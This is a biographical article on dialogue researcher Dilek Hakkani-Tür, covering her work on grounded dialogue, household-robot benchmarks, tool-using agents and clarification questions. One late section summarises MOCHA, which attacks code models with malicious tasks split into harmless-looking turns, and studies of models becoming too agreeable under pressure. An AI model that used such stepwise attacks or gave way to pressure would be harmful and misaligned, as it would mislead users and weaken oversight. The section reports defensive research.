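Finding the right passage mattered most to a team's final standing. Success at this had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the standings, compared with 0.65 for a common measure of how closely the wording matched a human reply. The organizers' baseline did much worse on San Francisco than on familiar places, but the top two teams did slightly better on San Francisco. *How Robust r u?* (2021), part of the preparation for the next competition, found that baseline models built on written conversations performed poorly on spoken ones.

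A question such as "Is the WIFI reliable?" is even harder to answer, because guests disagree. *What do others think?* (Zhao, Gella and colleagues, 2023), with Hakkani-Tür as last author, presents data produced for the eleventh DSTC: 19,696 questions of this type, with replies based on 1,430 reviews of 143 hotels and restaurants. Crowd workers wrote the reviews specifically for the dataset, which avoided privacy and copyright problems but made them shorter than real ones.

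In this task, a system has to find every relevant comment and report the balance of opinion. The best selection model had an F-measure of 90.4 on subjects that had appeared in training and 73.9 on new subjects. Crowd workers then judged replies in 240 conversations, with the correct comments already supplied. They rated the best model's replies almost as appropriate as those written by people (4.58 and 4.70). The best model scored 3.98 for conveying guests' opinions correctly, compared with 4.50 for people.

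### False statements despite the right source

One question in that test was about the water pressure at a hotel called Cityroomz. GPT-2 and BART, another language model, both received the five relevant reviews, all of which were negative. GPT-2's answer still included the claim that "some guests found the water pressure to be very good", and BART's answer included one person who had had a good experience.

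Kim and colleagues had found similar errors in 2020. In one conversation about a restaurant, only street parking was available, according to the passage. The grounded model replied "Yes it does" and offered to make a reservation, although the user had already booked a table. Better retrieval would not have prevented these errors, because the models misused correct passages.

Zhao and colleagues added a program that marked each comment as positive or negative before the language model processed it. This raised BART's score for conveying opinions from 3.56 to 3.80, and in the Cityroomz example BART's output now contained only complaints.

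Grounding did prevent some false statements. According to the passage about another restaurant, it preferred cash and took Mastercard and Visa for purchases of at least $20. When asked about payment without the passage, GPT-2 generated a reply that the restaurant took all major credit cards. With the passage, its reply was that the restaurant accepted cash, which was true but left out the cards.

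A faithful reply can also repeat a source's mistake. In a sample conversation from Topical-Chat, one worker says that the Earth will be "helium free by the end of the 21st century", a doubtful forecast that sounds like one of the fun facts. The accuracy scores in the DSTC would not detect such an error, because they measured agreement with a passage. Grounding does reliably provide a text to check the reply against.

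### TEACh: instructions for a household robot

Hakkani-Tür's group also worked on embodied agents, which have to act on what a person says. *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason et al., 2021), whose last two authors were Gokhan Tur and Hakkani-Tür, paired crowd workers to do chores in a simulated house. One worker, the Commander, knew the chore and could look up where things were but could not touch anything. The Commander exchanged typed messages with the Follower, who could move around and handle objects but did not know the chore.

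*Don't Copy the Teacher* (2022) describes a typical case. The Commander asks for coffee in a clean mug and says the mugs are in the microwave. The Follower asks how many to make, and the Commander answers one. The Follower then has to fetch a mug, wash it in the sink and use the coffee machine.

The pairs completed about three quarters of 4,365 sessions, and the dataset contains 3,047 of the successful ones. The Follower took an average of 55 actions to make coffee and 295 to prepare breakfast.

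Padmakumar and colleagues then put a program in the Follower's place. In one test it received the conversation and actions up to a certain point and had to carry out the next part of the chore. In a harder test it received the complete conversation and had to do the whole chore from the beginning. It succeeded only if every object that should have changed ended up in the right state. The baseline was an adapted Episodic Transformer, a network that predicts actions from language, images and previous actions. Its best success rates were:

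| Test | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Next part of the chore | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Next part, images and actions only | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Whole chore | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The second row shows results for a version that did not use the conversation. It did nearly as well as the full model, so most of the full model's limited success did not depend on understanding language. On ALFRED, an earlier benchmark with written instructions and no dialogue, the original network had reached 38.2% in familiar rooms and 8.6% in new ones.

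In a further test, programs played both roles, using rules that the researchers had spent about 150 hours writing by hand. The programs completed 24.4% of the chores, including more than half of the coffee tasks but none of the breakfast tasks. This figure is not comparable with those in the table because this Commander sent the Follower exact action names and screen positions.

### SimBot and Alexa Arena

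Hakkani-Tür designed the Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge, which applied the socialbot competition's format to simulated robots. *Alexa, play with robot* (Shi, Ball and colleagues, 2023), an overview she co-wrote, describes university teams competing to build robot assistants that complete tasks in a virtual environment. Amazon released TEACh alongside the challenge. It also planned a benchmark phase open to people outside the teams, which *Amazon Reveals Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge Competitors* called a first for the Alexa Prize.

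Ten teams reached the live phase in early 2023. Customers could say "Alexa, play with robot" to an Echo Show or Fire TV device, direct a team's robot through a game and rate it, according to the University of Illinois' *Illinois Team, KingFisher, One of Ten Teams to Advance* (2023). KingFisher came from the University of Illinois, which Hakkani-Tür joined later that year.

*Alexa Arena* (Gao, Thattai and colleagues, 2023), which Hakkani-Tür co-authored, presented a simulation platform that was also based on games. Most simulators aimed at realism and were awkward for ordinary people to use. Arena had scores, hints and a map, and its 336 objects included a freeze ray and a time machine that repairs broken things. Robots could go directly to a named room or object, so the tasks tested planning and object handling more than navigation.

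The accompanying dataset had more than 46,000 instructions in about 9,000 sessions. A planning program with full knowledge of the scene first performed each task. Crowd workers then watched a video of it, wrote instructions for a robot, and added questions the robot might ask, with answers. The better of two baselines completed 27.0% of the missions from instructions alone and 33.9% when it also had the questions and answers. The other, a version of the Episodic Transformer, improved only from 18.4% to 19.0%.

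Because people had chosen the questions, the gain shows that clarification can help, but not that the robot could identify when to ask for it. Results also varied widely by task. With questions and answers, the better model succeeded 87.6% of the time at operating a device and 2.8% of the time at changing an object's color and delivering it.

The TEACh and Arena percentages come from early baselines and are a poor guide to current systems. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent built on Google's Gemini model that talks with a user while acting in three-dimensional virtual worlds. It can explore before answering a question when it needs to. Evaluation has also broadened. *Embodied Arena* (2025), which is unrelated to Amazon's platform, combines many benchmarks and tests general-purpose models alongside specialized ones. TEACh remains in use, and *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) draws on its chores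 to test agents that control a robot by writing code.

### Teaching and editing

While at Amazon, Hakkani-Tür taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz, as a distinguished visiting instructor. From 2019 to 2021 she was editor-in-chief of the journal *IEEE/ACM Transactions on Audio, Speech and Language Processing*. She had been an associate editor of its predecessor, *IEEE Transactions on Audio, Speech and Language Processing*, from 2005 to 2008. She served on ISCA's advisory council from 2015 to 2019 and was an IEEE Distinguished Industry Speaker in 2021.

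## Professor at the University of Illinois, since 2023

Hakkani-Tür left Amazon in 2023 to become a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. She has taught courses there on conversational AI and on advanced topics in natural language processing. She is also an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Health Science, according to the Siebel School. The Amazon Scholar program lets academics work on the company's research problems while keeping their university posts.

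She and Gokhan Tur founded the university's ConvAI (conversational AI) Lab in 2024. It had ten doctoral and three master's students in 2024–2025, according to *Faculty Profile* (2026), a set of notes for a prospective doctoral student. The lab's funders include Amazon, Microsoft, the US Department of Education, and the defense and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA. The informal notes give 2024 as the year she arrived at Illinois, but her biography in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Dilek Hakkani-Tür* gives 2023.

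### The partnership with Gokhan Tur

Tur and Hakkani-Tür both completed their doctorates under Kemal Oflazer in 2000, when they were already publishing together. Like her, Tur had also spent time at Johns Hopkins and SRI. Their later posts overlap for much of the time, as the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Gokhan Tur* shows:

| Years | Hakkani-Tür | Tur |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2005 or 2006 | AT&T | AT&T |
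| 2006–2010 | ICSI | SRI |
| 2010–2016 | Microsoft | Microsoft, with a period at Apple in 2014–2015 |
| 2016–2018 | Google | Google |
| 2018–2020 | Amazon | Uber |
| 2020–2023 | Amazon | Amazon |
| Since then | Illinois and Amazon | Illinois and Airbnb |

Hakkani-Tür and Tur's joint papers include work on active learning at AT&T and on slot filling at Microsoft. When they worked at different companies, Tur was the architect for conversational understanding on Apple's Siri team and later a founding area director at Uber AI.

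Hakkani-Tür and Tur worked together on TEACh at Amazon. dblp's publication list for Hakkani-Tür also lists them both on *Alexa Teacher Model* (2022), which concerns training very large language models and then distilling them, or training smaller models to imitate them. Tur is a research professor at Illinois and a distinguished scientist at Airbnb AI.

### One model for conversation and tools

The dialogue systems that Hakkani-Tür worked on for most of her career worked with a fixed set of services, and connecting them to a new one required new training data. Language agents, large language models that operate other software through its programming interfaces (APIs), are more flexible, but they are not usually trained to keep track of what a user wants over many turns. In *Can a Single Model Master Both Multi-turn Conversations and Tool Use?* (2025), Acikgoz, Greer and colleagues tested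 both kinds of system and found that each did poorly at the other's specialty. Hakkani-Tür and Tur were the last two authors.

The team's answer was CoALM, a model trained on both skills at once. Its training data combined conversations and API calls in the ReAct format, in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. For a restaurant booking, an example of this type might run as follows:

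1. The user asks for a table for four on Friday.
2. The model reasons that the time is missing and asks for it.
3. The user answers. The model reasons that it has every detail and calls the restaurant's booking API.
4. The API returns a confirmation number, which the model passes on to the user.

The researchers trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. These models outperformed the leading specialized models and GPT-4o on three benchmarks. One was MultiWOZ 2.4, a later version of the booking conversations that Hakkani-Tür's group had used at Amazon. The others, BFCL V3 and API-Bank, test how well a model calls software.

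This is good evidence that one model can learn both skills. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have overtaken it, so the comparison does not show where CoALM would rank today. The benchmarks also do not measure whether people would find CoALM pleasant or reliable to use.

Agents can also overuse tools. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples explaining when a tool was necessary and when the model could answer from its training. Tool use fell by 24% while performance rose by more than 37%, and models with 7 billion parameters matched one with 70 billion.

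### Scoring a whole conversation

The usual scores for task-oriented dialogue look only at the conversation as a whole. An agent can tell a user the wrong price halfway through and still get full marks for booking the right hotel. Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TD-EVAL*, again with Hakkani-Tür as last author, therefore judged every reply on three points:

- **Cohesion:** whether the reply fits the conversation so far.
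- **Consistency with the database:** whether it agrees with the information the system retrieved.
- **Compliance with policy:** whether it follows the rules the agent is supposed to obey.

A second step compares whole dialogues from two systems and picks the better one. In tests on MultiWOZ 2.4 and Tau-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the method caught errors that conventional scores missed and agreed more closely with human judgments. This is also a reason for caution about CoALM's MultiWOZ result, since a good overall score can hide mistakes made during a dialogue.

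*YourBench* (2025) presents a tool for making custom tests of models, since public benchmarks may not cover the material an organization cares about. Hakkani-Tür and Tur wrote the paper with Sumuk Shashidhar, then an undergraduate at Illinois, and researchers at the AI company Hugging Face. Shashidhar used the tool to test models on Hugging Face's internal data, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science.

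### When an agent should ask

Several of the Illinois papers are about deciding when to ask a question, which the robots in the Alexa Arena experiments did not have to do for themselves.

*ReSpAct* (Dongre, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended ReAct so that a model could speak to the user between reasoning and acting, instead of guessing when a request was ambiguous. With GPT-4, it raised the success rate by 6 percentage points in AlfWorld, a text-based household simulation, and by 4 in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

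In a later paper, *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask users questions instead of guessing. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its behavior receives. Their reward balances asking against acting, because a model rewarded for every question would ask too many, and one never rewarded for asking would guess. Training raised the task completion rate by 20.14 percentage points without lengthening conversations. However, the training dialogues were synthetic, and real users may give less helpful answers.

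When several agents share a task, they also need to decide which one should ask the user for clarification. Mostly the same team studied this in *MAC* (2026). On MultiWOZ 2.4, letting the agents ask for clarification raised the success rate from 54.5% to 62.3%. It also shortened the average conversation from 6.53 turns to 4.86, because the agents collected the information they needed at the start.

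*DocCHA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical diagnosis system that asks about symptoms and then medical history before linking possible causes and effects. At each stage, it uses confidence scores to choose its next question. On two collections of Chinese medical consultations, its diagnostic accuracy was up to 5.18% higher than with ordinary prompting of models such as GPT-4o. Existing consultations are an imperfect test of a system that asks its own questions, because they don't include patients' answers to questions the doctor never asked.

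### Detecting a misunderstanding

An agent may also need to ask because it has misunderstood the user. *Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, including Tur and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) addresses this problem in dialogue state tracking, the task of recording every slot the user has filled so far.

They added a classifier, called an accountability head, to a large language model. The language model writes the record, and the classifier estimates whether each slot has come up in the conversation. Disagreement between the two indicates a likely error. With made-up numbers, a request for a train ticket might produce:

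| Slot | Probability that it came up | Language model's record | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.95 | Friday | None |
| Destination | 0.97 | Empty | Left out |
| Number of tickets | 0.04 | 2 | Made up |

The agent can then correct the record itself or check with the user. The researchers measured the results by joint goal accuracy:

joint goal accuracy = turns with every slot correct / all turns

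This measure is strict because one wrong slot makes the whole turn wrong. Adding the classifier raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and letting the agent correct the errors it detected raised it further, from 67.13% to 70.51%. Asking the user to confirm doubtful details brought a similar gain.

The researchers called such a confirmation a "friction turn". It deliberately slows the conversation down, because people tend to accept an AI system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. The experiments measured the accuracy of the record, but not whether people became more careful. A classifier that only detects whether a slot came up would also miss a wrong value, such as Thursday instead of Friday.

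The idea is close to active learning, except that the doubtful cases go to the user instead of a transcriber.

An agent that asks good questions can still lose track of the answers. In *When Attention Closes*, Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), including Hakkani-Tür, looked for the cause inside the models. They analyzed attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, and residual representations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Analyzing both could help distinguish information that a model no longer reaches from information that it still carries but does not use.

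### Choosing which data to generate

Active learning returned in a new form in 2026. It depends on an acquisition function, a formula that scores how useful an example would be for training. At AT&T the score came from the recognizer's confidence. Agarwal, Stoica and colleagues (2026), with Hakkani-Tür as last author, used acquisition functions to train a language model that writes new examples. They called the method AcquisitionSynthesis. If a(x) is the score of example x, the difference is:

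- **Active learning:** choose the x with the highest a(x) from an existing collection.
- **AcquisitionSynthesis:** train a generator, with a(x) as its reward, to write examples that score highly.

The researchers then trained other models on the generated examples. These "student" models improved by 2% to 7% on mathematics, medical questions and coding, and were less likely to forget what they had learned before. The gains were on tasks similar to the training data, and a program can check the answers in all three subjects. Many conversations have no single right answer, so the result does not show that the method would work for dialogue.

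Another weakness of synthetic data is that a model trained on it normally cannot surpass the model that generated it. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limit by identifying what made carefully chosen reference examples good and using that to guide the generator. A small model trained on the resulting 10,000 pairs of instructions and responses reached a win rate of 43.96% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate is corrected for length because longer answers tend to win.

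Hakkani-Tür has also studied how a small model can guide a large one. In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) had a small model write plain-language rules about one person's preferences, which a much larger model then followed when writing emails and articles. This method produced better personalized text than the standard methods they compared it with. It is related to weak-to-strong learning, in which a less capable model supervises the training of a more capable one, but here the large model received no further training.

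### Safe replies and persuasion

Some of Hakkani-Tür's work on safety began at Amazon and came out after she had left. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to stop chatbots from producing toxic replies without retraining them. When a conversation becomes unsafe, the system finds similar conversations with safe replies and shows them to the model as examples. This resembles knowledge grounding but retrieves examples of good behavior instead of facts. The method performed about as well as existing safety methods, and the replies remained coherent and engaging.

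A harmful request can be harder to recognize when it is spread over several turns. In *MOCHA*, Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested code-writing models against malicious tasks split into harmless-looking steps. Both open and commercial models were vulnerable, especially over several turns. Training on the team's examples made models refuse more of these requests while preserving their coding ability. On other collections of attacks, refusals rose by up to 32.4%.

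Language models can also change their answers under pressure. *Persuade Me if You Can* (2025), which Hakkani-Tür wrote with Tur and two others, presents a framework for measuring how well models persuade and how easily they are persuaded. In *From Fact to Judgment* (2026), Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür asked models whether a statement was correct, then put the same statement into a short dialogue and asked whether the speaker was correct. In both versions, they also told the model that its answer was wrong.

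Changing the wording shifted performance by 9.24% on average. GPT-4o-mini became too agreeable and a small Llama model became too critical, so no single correction would fix both. This matters for research as well as for users, because language models now do much of the grading of other models' conversations.

### Her own statements

In February 2024, Hakkani-Tür gave a keynote entitled "Challenges for Conversational AI in the Era of LLM" at a Columbia University symposium on how generative AI affects public discourse. The symposium's announcement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* (2024), mentions predictions of disinformation and threats to free elections.

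Her talk focused on the technical problems of combining different sources of knowledge and making dialogue systems safer and more accurate. In *Navigating Generative AI and its Impact on the Future of Public Discourse*, Fan (2024) reports that she said dialogue research "has attracted so much attention" because large language models are so good at producing natural-sounding replies, and that she called this period "exciting times" for computer science. Her choice of subjects is consistent with her results at Amazon, where fluent replies still contained false statements.

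### ACL fellowship and offices

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for research on language processing, named Hakkani-Tür one of its nine new fellows in 2024. The nominating committee cited her "significant contributions" to modeling conversational dialogue, to spoken language understanding and to machine learning for dialogue systems. She said the news surprised her and made her "super happy". Although she had changed employers several times since her PhD, she said, "my passion and enthusiasm on the topic are intact" (Adams, 2024, *CS professor Dilek Hakkani-Tür named 2024 ACL Fellow*). In 2026 she received an award for excellence in research from the dean of Illinois' engineering college (*Faculty Profile*).

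She is co-editor-in-chief of the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* for 2024–2027, and in 2024 she was on the board of the ACL's North American chapter. From 2023 to 2025 she was president of SIGDIAL, the ACL's special interest group on discourse and dialogue, which had 417 members in 2025, according to the ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025).

Her faculty page still describes her as SIGDIAL's president, but members elected Alexandros Papangelis to the post for 2025–2027 (SIGdial, 2025). Papangelis was one of her co-authors on the study of hotel and restaurant reviews. In the same election, members chose Giuseppe Riccardi, who worked with her on the first active learning experiments at AT&T, for the group's advisory board.
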